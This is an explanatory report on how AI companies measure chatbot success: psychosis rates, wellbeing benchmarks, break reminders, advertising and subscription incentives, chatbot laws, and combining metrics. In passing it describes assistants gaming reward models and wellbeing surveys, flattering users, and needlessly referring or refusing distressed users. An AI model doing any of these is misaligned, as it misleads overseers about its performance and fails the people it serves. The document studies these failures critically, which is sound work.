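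Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely showed signs of emotional use, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* warns that averages across the whole platform may not reveal what happens to such a small group.

Rare conditions are difficult to count, because even a few mistakes about everyone else can swamp the real cases. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 630 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, for an apparent rate of 0.16%, more than twice the truth. The company can correct for this if it knows the error rates:

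true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example the formula gives (0.163% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which is 0.07%. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 0.12% and the company still believes it is 0.1%, the corrected estimate will be 0.09%, nearly a third too high. False alarms also add up, so someone who has 50 conversations in a week, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Heavy users will therefore look more troubled than they are unless the company allows for how many conversations they have.

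These counts are still far more sensitive to rare harm than an average is. Suppose users rate their lives from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and a psychotic episode lowers a person's rating by 4 points. If a new version of the assistant doubles the share of users affected, from 0.07% to 0.14%, the average falls by:

0.0007 × 4 = 0.0028 points, or 0.0014 standard deviations

The company would need about eight million completed surveys per version to detect that. If it counted the affected users instead, it would need about 34,000 users per version with a perfect classifier, or about 77,000 with the imperfect one above.

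OpenAI's estimates don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. People experience psychosis without chatbots, and some of them will use ChatGPT during an episode. Comparing rates between users randomly assigned to different versions would give much better evidence of harm. A company that monitors only its companion product could also miss much of its users' emotional attachment. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people often first receive emotional support from AI by chance, while using a general assistant for a task, and that a good experience makes them more likely to turn to AI for support next time and less likely to turn to a person.

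### What benchmarks can check

A company can test a model before anyone uses it by giving it a fixed set of messages and scoring its replies. EUDAIMONIA, by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, does this to check for engagement hooks, flattery and other faults. HumaneBench, released in 2025 by Building Humane Technology, uses about 800 scenarios, including a teenager who asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. It tests each model with its normal instructions, with an instruction to put wellbeing first, and with an instruction to ignore wellbeing. Most models behaved harmfully when told to ignore wellbeing, so a good score under normal instructions is weak evidence of how the same model will behave under a different system prompt.

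Warmth can also make an assistant less helpful. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests for "goal displacement", in which an assistant attends to someone's feelings and neglects what they need. In one of its prompts, a person has just lost their job and has two months of savings, and in another, a person has had chest pain for three days. A kind reply to the person with chest pain that never mentions seeing a doctor would be a serious failure, though a user might give it a thumbs-up.

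Benchmarks are inexpensive and repeatable, so they're useful for catching a bad update before launch. But they score the reply, not what happens to the person. A test can check that the assistant told someone with chest pain to get medical help, but not whether they went. A short test will also miss harm that builds up gradually. Telling someone once that a new boyfriend is "probably just busy" is reasonable, but repeating it every night for two months may keep them from seeing that he has lost interest.

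To test whether a benchmark predicts wellbeing, a company could randomly assign users for a month to several versions of its assistant that score differently on it. If users of the higher-scoring versions were no better off, the benchmark would still be a useful check on the assistant's conduct, but a poor target.

### A mode judged by what happens later

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would have to opt in. Ordinary assistants could keep optimising for immediate preferences in tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can usually judge an answer right away.

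In the new mode, users would pick a role for the assistant. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. Suppose someone asks a coach at midnight to help write an angry resignation letter. The assistant might remind them that they had said they wanted a reference from this manager, and suggest waiting until morning. It would still write the letter if they wanted it. The company would later ask users whether they had made progress or regretted their decisions, and would run the same tests after every major update.

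The training is harder to design than the roles. Suppose that person stays in the job and is much happier six months later. The midnight conversation may have helped, but so might a new manager, a pay rise or any of the assistant's hundreds of other replies in the meantime. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. If one reply changes a later wellbeing score by 0.01 standard deviations, a company would need about 157,000 completed surveys in each group to detect the effect. At a 2% response rate, it would have to send the survey to nearly eight million people per group.

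Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The least demanding is to reward features of a reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that those features lead to better outcomes. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes, which researchers would have to collect over weeks or months.

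A model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation falls between these. Suppose it puts the chance that the user will later be glad at 50% at first, 60% after the assistant's first reply, 55% after the second and 80% after the third. Each reply is credited with the change in the prediction, so the three replies get +10, −5 and +25 points. The credits always add up to the last prediction minus the first, here 30 points, so the assistant can't gain by lowering the prediction and raising it again. It could still gain by ending on a reply that only sounds promising, unless the company later replaces the final prediction with the real outcome. The predictions also have to be accurate, and Meta's V12 showed how a chatbot can learn to write replies that its reward model scores too highly.

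A company can make some use of long-term outcomes without working out how much each reply contributed to them. It could randomly assign people who had chosen the wellbeing mode to one of two versions of the assistant, survey them three months later and keep the version whose users reported doing better. This test wouldn't show which replies had helped, and it would be too slow to guide daily training.

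### How a wellbeing target could go wrong

Companies that optimise for wellbeing have to decide what is good for people, and users may disagree with them. Someone who asks for a cake recipe probably doesn't want to hear about sugar, and a person might knowingly prefer a risky career, a difficult relationship or six hours of role-play. Pushing back can also fail to change what people do, since they sometimes resist advice because it feels heavy-handed.

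Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that users would choose the mode and could leave it at any time. If the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, based on the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. They also argue that the present arrangement isn't neutral, because companies already influence people's lives through products built around engagement and retention, without telling them what the target is. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer users, and want outsiders to be able to check those too.

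This mostly answers the objection, but it reaches fewer people. Few people change a default, as Facebook's parent company found with hidden like counts. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The people who choose a coach may also be those who need one least. A company could ask everyone to choose a role when they first seek personal advice, which would reach more people without deciding for them.

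A target based on signs of distress could lead to needless referrals. An assistant can avoid blame by telling anyone who sounds unhappy to see a therapist, including someone who is sad because their dog died last week. With the classifier in the earlier example, referring every flagged user would reach 630 people who might need help and about 1,000 who don't. That could be worthwhile if the referral is one sentence at the end of a useful reply, but not if the assistant refuses to continue the conversation. A company should count unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones.

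An assistant can game wellbeing surveys, just as it can game ratings. If it is rewarded for next week's wellbeing score, it might learn to tell users how far they have come, or to be especially kind just before the survey. Like a success rate, the average score can rise just because unhappy people leave. To limit both problems, the company could survey people outside the chat, at times the assistant can't predict, and include those who have stopped using it.

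The surveys put users' privacy at risk. To learn which conversations led to regret, a company must link, for example, what someone said about their marriage to how they felt about it months later, and a leak of those records could do great harm. Anderson and colleagues would collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. Keeping labels instead of full conversations, as Phang and colleagues did, reduces the risk, although a label such as "dependent" is still sensitive. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so requiring consent probably makes the results less representative.

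### Break reminders and dashboards

A company can avoid some of these problems by showing people how they use the assistant and letting them judge for themselves. Anthropic took this approach in July 2026 with a feature in its assistant Claude that summarises a user's topics, tasks and busiest times over up to a year (*Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude*, 2026). Users can set quiet hours or a reminder to take a break after a certain time, and they can dismiss both. The feature also asks users questions, such as what they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster.

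A dashboard like this uses more personal material than a phone's screen-time report does. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) points out that chatbots raise the same questions about healthy use as social media, but with more intimate data. Anthropic says it leaves out incognito chats and any conversation connected to a health tool, and doesn't use the resulting insights for anything else. According to Anthropic's support page, the summary never leads with topics related to distress or gives counts for them. That is considerate, but seeing how often they do it might help someone who talks to Claude about their anxiety every night.

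The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* notes that, oddly, a tool for using Claude less can start another conversation with it. Once a user answers one of the reflective questions, the tool offers to talk the answer through with Claude.

Anthropic's announcement includes no evidence that the feature changes how people use Claude or how they feel, and OpenAI gave none for its break reminders when it introduced them in August 2025. The closest evidence comes from phones, where people given a tool to limit their future screen time used it to cut down substantially. They set their limits in advance, which may work better than a message people can dismiss mid-conversation. They were also given the tool as part of an experiment, whereas Claude users have to find the dashboard in the settings menu, and Anthropic creates the summary only if they open that page.

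A company could test its break reminders by showing them to a random half of the users who agree to take part. It would need to ask both groups a few weeks later whether they were happy with the time they had spent, because a fall in minutes of use might only mean that the reminders had interrupted people who were enjoying a story or finishing a proof. Anderson and colleagues doubt that such features can do much while training still rewards short-term approval. A reminder will probably have little effect if the reply above it ends by promising more important information.

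## How do prices, advertising and law favour one metric over another?

How a company earns money partly determines whether it wants its break reminders to work, because an extra hour of conversation raises profit under some pricing models and lowers it under others. Laws on chatbot design also affect the choice of metric, though most regulate what a chatbot says rather than what the company measures.

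### What one more hour is worth

A company can sell advertising, charge a flat subscription, charge for each unit of use, or charge for each result, like Intercom, which charges 99 cents per resolution. In every case it pays for the computing behind each reply.

The figures in this example are invented. Computing costs the provider 50 cents per hour of chat. A light user chats for 4 hours a month and completes 5 tasks, while a heavy user chats for 60 hours and completes 40. Advertising brings in 90 cents per hour of chat. Users pay $20 a month for a subscription, 75 cents an hour for metered use, or $1 per completed task.

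| How the company charges | Monthly profit, light user | Monthly profit, heavy user | Profit from one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $1.60 | $24 | +$0.40 |
| Flat subscription | $18 | −$10 | −$0.50 |
| Per unit of use | $1 | $15 | +$0.25 |
| Per result | $3 | $10 | −$0.50, or +$0.50 if the hour completes another task |

A company that sells advertising earns the most from heavy users, so a team that raises minutes per user also raises profit. If the company charges a flat fee instead, a heavy user costs it $10 a month, which is why subscriptions often have usage limits. The venture capital firm a16z, which argues for putting ads in AI, says some programmers plan their sleep around those limits.

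Metered pricing also rewards longer use, but the customer sees the bill and can object if an agent takes twenty steps to do a two-step job. That check can be weak, as it was at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which let its spending per pull request rise more than tenfold. Charging per result rewards finishing quickly, but it also gives the provider a reason to define "result" loosely.

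### OpenAI's promise about time spent

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. Under the first four, advertising has to support the company's mission of making AI widely available, ads don't influence answers, advertisers don't see conversations, and users can turn off personalisation or pay for a plan without ads. The fifth includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

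A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that OpenAI's promise about time looks harder to keep than the ones about banner ads and personal data. The promise is also fairly narrow, since it doesn't mention messages, sessions or active days. OpenAI could keep it while pursuing a goal like the one in its October 2025 memo, which was to increase daily active users by 5%, because people can open ChatGPT on more days and spend less time on each.

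The test began on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system chose ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. People on the free plan could turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue grew from $100 million in March to $1 billion by the end of August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. By October more than 100,000 advertisers were using the platform, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annualised rate had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. This may be a seasonal peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

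How far this money depends on longer conversations is a matter of how OpenAI prices the ads:

ad revenue = messages × share of messages with an ad × revenue per ad shown

When OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT, it charged $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents per view. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that the price fell to as little as $25 per thousand within ten weeks, and OpenAI then let advertisers bid $3 to $5 per click. At $4 a click, 1.5% of views must lead to a click for OpenAI to earn the original 6 cents per view. By late August, most campaigns paid by the click or used bidding tuned to an outcome such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

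When advertisers pay by click or sale, revenue depends less on how much time people spend with an assistant. The company then has more incentive to steer conversations towards things people can buy than to prolong them. A five-minute conversation comparing dishwashers may well lead to a click, while a two-hour conversation about a divorce probably won't. OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health.

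Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress* cites eMarketer forecasts that suggest how the incentive could change. eMarketer expects revenue per query to rise from 0.2 cents in 2026 to 4.1 cents in 2030, and annual revenue per user to rise from $3.50 to $60. Dividing revenue per user by revenue per query gives about 1,750 queries per user in 2026 and 1,460 in 2030. The 2026 figure is sensitive to rounding, but the forecast growth clearly doesn't rely on people using ChatGPT much more.

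But each extra query would bring in about 20 times as much ad revenue in 2030 as in 2026. If an hour of chat contains 30 queries, ads would bring in 6 cents an hour at the 2026 rate and $1.23 at the 2030 rate. With the invented computing cost of 50 cents an hour, an extra hour of chat would lose money in 2026 and make money in 2030. So a company's good behaviour in its first year of ads is weak evidence of how it will behave in the fifth.

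### Anthropic, Hitzig and OpenAI's replies

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, says that Claude will stay free of ads. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore possible causes such as stress, habits or the bedroom, while one with ads also has to consider whether there is something to sell.

OpenAI's rule about independent answers is meant to keep ads from influencing what the assistant says, but Anthropic also objects to ads that stay outside the answer, because they give the company a reason to increase time spent and return visits even though the most useful exchange may be short. Anthropic adds that advertising tends to expand once a company builds it into revenue targets and product plans.

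Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because its income comes from business contracts and subscriptions. Being ad-free is also a selling point. The company ran Super Bowl commercials in which chatbots inserted product promotions into personal advice, and The Next Web reports that Claude's daily active users then rose by 11%. Anthropic hasn't committed to staying ad-free permanently, and promises only to explain its reasons if it changes the policy.

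Sam Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's principles rule out the kind of ads they depicted. In his full statement, printed in Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman responds to Anthropic's Super Bowl ad targeting ChatGPT* (2026), he also says that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" while OpenAI wants to reach billions who can't pay for subscriptions. Access is a serious argument for ads, although Claude has a free version too. But Altman doesn't answer the point about time spent. OpenAI addressed it in January, though only with a promise.

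OpenAI's commercial interest is at least as strong. The Next Web reports that the company is projected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and aims to earn $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suggests that ads could also pay for giving free users the most powerful models, in the hope that those users will become more engaged.

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the ad test began. In a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, she says she doesn't think ads are immoral and expects the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. But she fears that ad revenue will create "strong incentives to override its own rules", as she believes happened at Facebook. She thinks the risk is greater because people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious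 beliefs, believing they weren't being sold anything.

Hitzig also points to reports that OpenAI was already optimising for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. The 2025 memo supports the claim about daily users. The claim about flattery is less certain, because no published account of the HH version shows that the company set out to flatter users. The memo and the HH version both came before the ads, so advertising can't be the only reason a company chases daily users; competition and investors' expectations can be enough.

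She proposes three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge to subsidise free access. A board with independent experts and users' representatives could have binding authority over the use of conversations for ads. A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for users could control their data. All three could restrain a company, but only the surcharge would replace the ad revenue that makes an extra hour of free use profitable. The other two would limit targeting but still let a company show more ads in longer chats.

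OpenAI's later statements mostly concern the separation between ads and answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes an ad-selection system that is separate from the one that writes replies. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer, but it doesn't affect which metric OpenAI uses to choose its next model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) repeats the promises about privacy, labelling and independent answers but not the one about time spent. The omission may mean little, because the post is mainly for advertisers.

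### What usage figures show since the ads began

The analytics firm Apptopia estimates that the time ChatGPT's daily active users spent on it fell 18%, from 25.2 minutes a day on March 2, 2026, to 20.6 minutes on May 11. Among the most engaged tenth of users, it fell 14.5%. Digiday, which published the figures, says they don't show a direct link between the ads and the decline.

If OpenAI had been trying to keep people talking, it wasn't succeeding. Little else is clear from the figures. Time spent had been broadly stable in the first weeks after ads appeared, and WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort* reports that under 20% of users saw ads on a typical day that spring. Ads would have had to drive those users away in large numbers to produce an 18% fall overall.

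An influx of light users could lower the average without anyone cutting back. But if newcomers spent 10 minutes a day, ChatGPT would have needed 43 of them for every 100 existing daily users to explain the whole fall. That is a lot for ten weeks, so they probably explain some of it at most. Students finishing their courses, a new model or a change in Apptopia's sample could also have contributed. Even a real fall in minutes might reflect annoyance with ads, quicker answers or work handed over to agents.

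OpenAI says it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in the first weeks of its ad test, but it doesn't name the metrics. A better test would withhold ads from a random group of eligible users for several months. Leathern's *OpenAI and the (Ads) Lessons of Social Media* explains that Statsig, a company OpenAI agreed to buy in September 2025, makes software for running such "holdout" groups.

A holdout group that sees no ads would help measure how people react to seeing them. It would miss any effect of advertising on the assistant itself, because both groups would use the same model. If the need for ad revenue led OpenAI to launch a chattier version, people with and without ads would get it on the same day, and so might paying subscribers. Outsiders could detect that more easily if the company published the metrics it used to approve each launch.

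### Subscriptions reward renewal

A flat fee removes the direct reward for longer use, but it makes renewal very valuable. On average:

value of a subscriber = (monthly fee − monthly computing cost) ÷ share who cancel each month

The light user in the invented example pays $20 a month and costs $2 in computing. If 3.6% of subscribers cancel each month, as in YipitData's receipts, that user is worth $500 over time. Cutting cancellations to 3% raises the value to $600, while halving the computing cost raises it only to about $528. A subscription company therefore has good reason to watch its renewal rate.

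Like other forms of retention, renewal can come from habit or switching costs as well as from better answers. In the example, a subscriber who has forgotten to cancel and never opens the assistant is slightly more profitable than the light user, since the company saves the $2. That subscriber counts as a renewal just as someone who finds the assistant indispensable does.

A flat fee can also make an assistant do too little. If more thorough work costs the company money and users can't easily judge the result, the company has a reason to use a cheaper model or stop early. Someone checking an employment contract might get a quick, confident summary that misses a clause about repaying a bonus.

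Expensive plans restore some of the company's incentive to increase engagement. Hitzig notes that the top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. If the heavy user in the example moved from the $20 plan to a $200 one without using it more, a $10 loss would become a $170 profit. The company therefore benefits when people use the cheaper plan enough to reach its limit and upgrade.

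### Which laws touch the metrics?

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for companion chatbots, meaning those that can sustain a relationship with a user. The table covers the rules on time and engagement and omits those on suicide and sexual content.

| Rule | Takes effect | What it requires during long use | Limits on engagement tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | A reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human | None |
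| California SB 243 | January 2026 | For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break | None |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | A reminder every three hours that it isn't human, or every hour for minors | Bans manipulative techniques with minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | For likely minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break | Bars simulated romance or emotional dependence with minors |
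| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Draft | A reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use | Bars addiction as a design goal and obstacles to leaving |

California considered regulating engagement more directly. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop AI companions "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The final text has no such requirement, so a company can comply while still using minutes of use as its main metric.

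Even the break reminder depends on how the company defines continuous use. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that California's law doesn't specify how long a pause must last to restart the clock. If the company used the usual 30-minute cut-off for sessions, a teenager could chat for 2 hours and 50 minutes, have dinner for 40 minutes, and chat for another 2 hours and 50 minutes without getting a reminder.

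Washington and Oregon restrict manipulative engagement more strongly than California does, so Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, warns companies that complying with California's law won't be enough. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists examples of manipulative engagement that a companion must avoid with minors, including prompting the user to return for emotional support, giving excessive praise to prolong use, and acting lonely or abandoned when the user wants to leave.

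That last ban doesn't protect adults, but it covers several of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested. The curiosity hook, which worked best, is harder to classify because it needn't involve any show of emotion. A court might treat it as a statement that discourages taking a break, which the bill also lists.

These protections also depend on what a company knows about its users' ages. California's apply when the company knows that a user is a minor, while Oregon's also apply when it has reason to believe so. OpenAI already tries to predict which accounts belong to people under 18 so that it can avoid showing them ads. Such a prediction would probably trigger Oregon's rule, but it's less clear whether it would count as knowledge in California.

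A general assistant may also legally count as a companion. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service and productivity, and Gluck thinks the state's definition of a companion could include multipurpose assistants. The privacy association IAPP warns that a company can easily end up running a companion chatbot if it uses a chatbot to build loyalty or engagement. An assistant that remembers a user's break-up and asks about it unprompted might raise retention but also create legal duties for the company.

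California, Washington and Oregon require companies to publish or report how often they refer users to crisis services. This count can rise because more users are in distress, because the product has grown, or because the company has become better at recognising distress. A company could lower the count by making its detector less sensitive, which would be much worse than reporting a high one.

China's draft comes closest to regulating the choice of metric. It would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It would also require emotional companions to let users leave promptly when they ask to. A target for long conversations wouldn't automatically break the rule, but a company might have trouble explaining how that target differed from trying to make users dependent.

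The European Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design, manipulative interfaces and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, after which Parliament and the member states would have to agree on the law. Easier cancellation would make renewal a better sign that people value an assistant. The Commission already treats usage data as evidence under existing law. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors used it at night.

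The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Such an inquiry can lead to a report or help the agency bring cases, but it doesn't require companies to use particular metrics.

Lawsuits can make some metrics riskier to use. In the trial that led to the $6 million verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026, the plaintiff's lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg about internal goals for increasing the time people spent on Instagram. A target in a planning document can therefore become evidence of what a company intended. The verdict concerned social media and video, and it doesn't bind other courts. There is less guidance for chatbots. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January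 2026 to settle several cases brought by families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design was at fault.

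## How can a company combine these measures and catch a misleading one?

Each of the five metrics misses something, so a company usually looks at several before a launch and needs a rule for what to do when they conflict. Suppose a company has four candidates to replace its current assistant. Chatty ends its replies with a teaser, Warm praises the user, Brisk answers briefly and focuses on the task, and Careful asks questions and sometimes disagrees. The figures in this example are invented.

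| Version | Minutes per user per day | Seven-day return | Thumbs-up rate | Verified completion | Regret a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 16 | 60% | 77% | 70% | 8% |
| Chatty | 22 | 61% | 78% | 67% | 11% |
| Warm | 19 | 64% | 85% | 69% | 10% |
| Brisk | 12 | 60% | 76% | 78% | 8% |
| Careful | 15 | 58% | 73% | 75% | 5% |

Verified completion covers only requests whose result someone can check. Regret is the share of surveyed users who wish they hadn't acted on an answer.

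Chatty scores highest on minutes of use. Warm scores highest on both return rate and thumbs-up ratings, as the flattering GPT-4o candidate did. Brisk completes the most tasks, and Careful leaves the fewest people with regrets.

### A single weighted score

Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, suggest combining the key metrics into one score that the company believes drives its long-term goals. They call it the overall evaluation criterion, or OEC. For the four candidates it could be:

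score = change in return + change in thumbs-up + change in completion − w × change in regret

Each change is measured in percentage points from the current version. The weight w is how many points of the other metrics the company would give up to avoid one more point of regret. Minutes of use don't count toward the score.

| Version | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2.5 | Score if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
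| Chatty | −4 | −8.5 | −13 |
| Warm | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Brisk | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Careful | 2 | 6.5 | 11 |

Warm scores highest if w is below 2, Careful if it is above about 2.7, and Brisk in between. Even Chatty can score highest if the company also adds five points for each extra minute. With w at 1, Chatty then scores 26 and Warm 24.

The choice of measures matters too. Return and thumbs-up ratings both respond to charm, so counting them separately rewards Warm twice for it. If the company averages the two before adding them to the score, Brisk leads Warm 7.5 to 3, even with w at 1.

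A weighted score makes a company write down its trade-offs, but lets a large gain in approval offset an increase in regret. Schultzberg and colleagues add that a good overall evaluation criterion (OEC) requires long research and wide agreement within the company. A company with varied products may need more than one OEC, and staff can struggle to interpret a complicated score.

### One target with limits

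Alternatively, the company can pick one metric to raise and set guardrails on the others.

| Target | Limits | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Regret up by at most 1 point, return down by at most 1 | Launch Brisk |
| Completion | The same, and minutes down by at most 2 | Keep the current version |
| Return | Regret up by at most 2 points, completion down by at most 1 | Launch Warm |
| Return | Regret up by at most 1 point, completion down by at most 1 | Keep the current version |

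In the last row, Brisk and Careful stay within the limits, but neither raises the return rate. Whether the company releases Warm therefore depends on one percentage point of permitted regret.

Real results also contain noise, so a harmless version can fail a guardrail by chance. If a version that changes nothing has an 80% chance of passing each of five guardrails, and the results are independent, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues show that a company has to allow for this when it plans the test. To keep the overall chance at 80%, the company can plan for a 96% chance of passing each guardrail, which takes nearly twice as many users.

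Some companies have made guardrails compulsory. Every test at Spotify has to monitor company-wide metrics, such as app stability, as well as some specific to the feature, according to *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026). Rydberg credits guardrails with the 42% of experiments rolled back, but elsewhere includes changes that simply failed to improve their target in that figure, so it is unclear how many rollbacks the guardrails caused. Spotify also has a commercial interest in these tests because it sells the software that runs them.

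Airbnb uses guardrails to trigger a review. A test also has to be large enough to measure harm with reasonable precision, so a team can't pass by running a tiny one. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports that the system flagged about 25 experiments a month and that Airbnb stopped about five of them after the affected teams had discussed them.

A metric works as a guardrail only if a bad result can stop a launch. In spring 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. That October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on AI to its baseline safety tests.

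A company can't determine from data how much regret to accept in exchange for more frequent use. Someone has to decide, and it probably shouldn't be the team whose launch depends on the decision. Under the approach Schultzberg and colleagues describe, the company can impose guardrails on every team while each team chooses what to improve. For an assistant, senior management could set the limits on regret and dependence after hearing from safety staff and users.

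### Different targets for different conversations

An average can hide opposite results in different kinds of conversation. Suppose 80% of the conversations behind the regret figures were tasks and 20% were requests for personal advice:

| Version | Completion of tasks | Regret after tasks | Regret after personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70% | 5% | 20% |
| Chatty | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Warm | 69% | 5% | 30% |
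| Brisk | 78% | 4% | 24% |
| Careful | 75% | 4% | 9% |

Brisk met the limit on regret because its overall figure stayed at 8%, but it raised regret among people seeking personal advice from 20% to 24%. If the company judges tasks by completion and advice by later regret, it will choose Brisk for tasks and Careful for advice. Together they would complete 78% of tasks and leave 5% of users with regrets, matching the best figure in each column of the original table.

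Anthropic's data supports treating some subjects separately. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and calls these two subjects exceptions.

The company now has to sort conversations correctly. If it sent a tenth of the advice conversations to Brisk by mistake, regret among people seeking advice would rise from 9% to 10.5%. Vecchione and colleagues also found that people change subject partway through a conversation, so a chat about a tax return may need to switch to Careful when the user mentions a divorce.

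### Predicting long-term results from short tests

All three rules use regret, which takes a month to measure, and a company may want to know about retention after six months or a year. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate long-term effects early. The company first takes older data that contains both early signals and the eventual outcome, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from the signals. It then runs a short experiment, uses the model to predict each user's outcome and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

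In the simplest case, the company multiplies the change in each early signal by that signal's weight in the model. Suppose past data gives:

predicted change in six-month retention = 5 × change in active days + 2 × change in completed tasks

The result is in percentage points, and both signals come from a user's first week. A version that adds 0.2 active days and 0.5 completed tasks per user has a predicted effect of 2 points.

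Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from people's outcomes in the first six quarters, using the patterns at three other sites. The estimates came close to the actual effects over nine years. For employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than if they had waited for the long-term results, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

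The key assumption is that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the early signals. Short-term data can't confirm this, because the outcome for people in the experiment isn't known yet. The past relationship between those signals and the outcome also has to hold for the new users. A World Bank blog gives the example of using Mexican records to interpret a job-training trial in Guatemala.

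A daily notification could easily break the key assumption. Suppose it adds 0.6 active days in the first week, so the formula predicts a gain of 3 points in retention. If those extra visits don't make anyone more likely to stay, and the notifications eventually drive away 2 users in 100, retention falls by 2 points instead. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant in a test, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Facebook saw the reverse when it sent fewer notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, describes both cases.

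Most participants thought such reversals were rare. Across 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is short compared with the two years of Facebook's quality experiment, and the participants agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce. They also said that reversals cluster in a few areas, including changes to content quality. Flattery and curiosity hooks seem closer to those cases than to ordinary layout changes, so the Netflix result is weak evidence that an AI company can rely on short tests.

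Participants found that an elaborate index often does little better than an early version of the same metric, such as seven-day return in place of six-month return. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes one exception, in a comparison of ways to choose which customers to target. An index built from early data matched the effect on 18-month revenue, whereas rules tuned directly to revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

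These platforms mostly wanted to predict use or revenue. Even a perfect forecast of retention would have the same weaknesses as a success metric as retention itself. The same method could predict regret, but the company would first need many past users to have answered the regret survey.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Companies with many past tests can check which early metrics moved in the same direction as the north star. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 tests of a recommendation system. They define a proxy's quality as:

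quality = r / √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of true effects)

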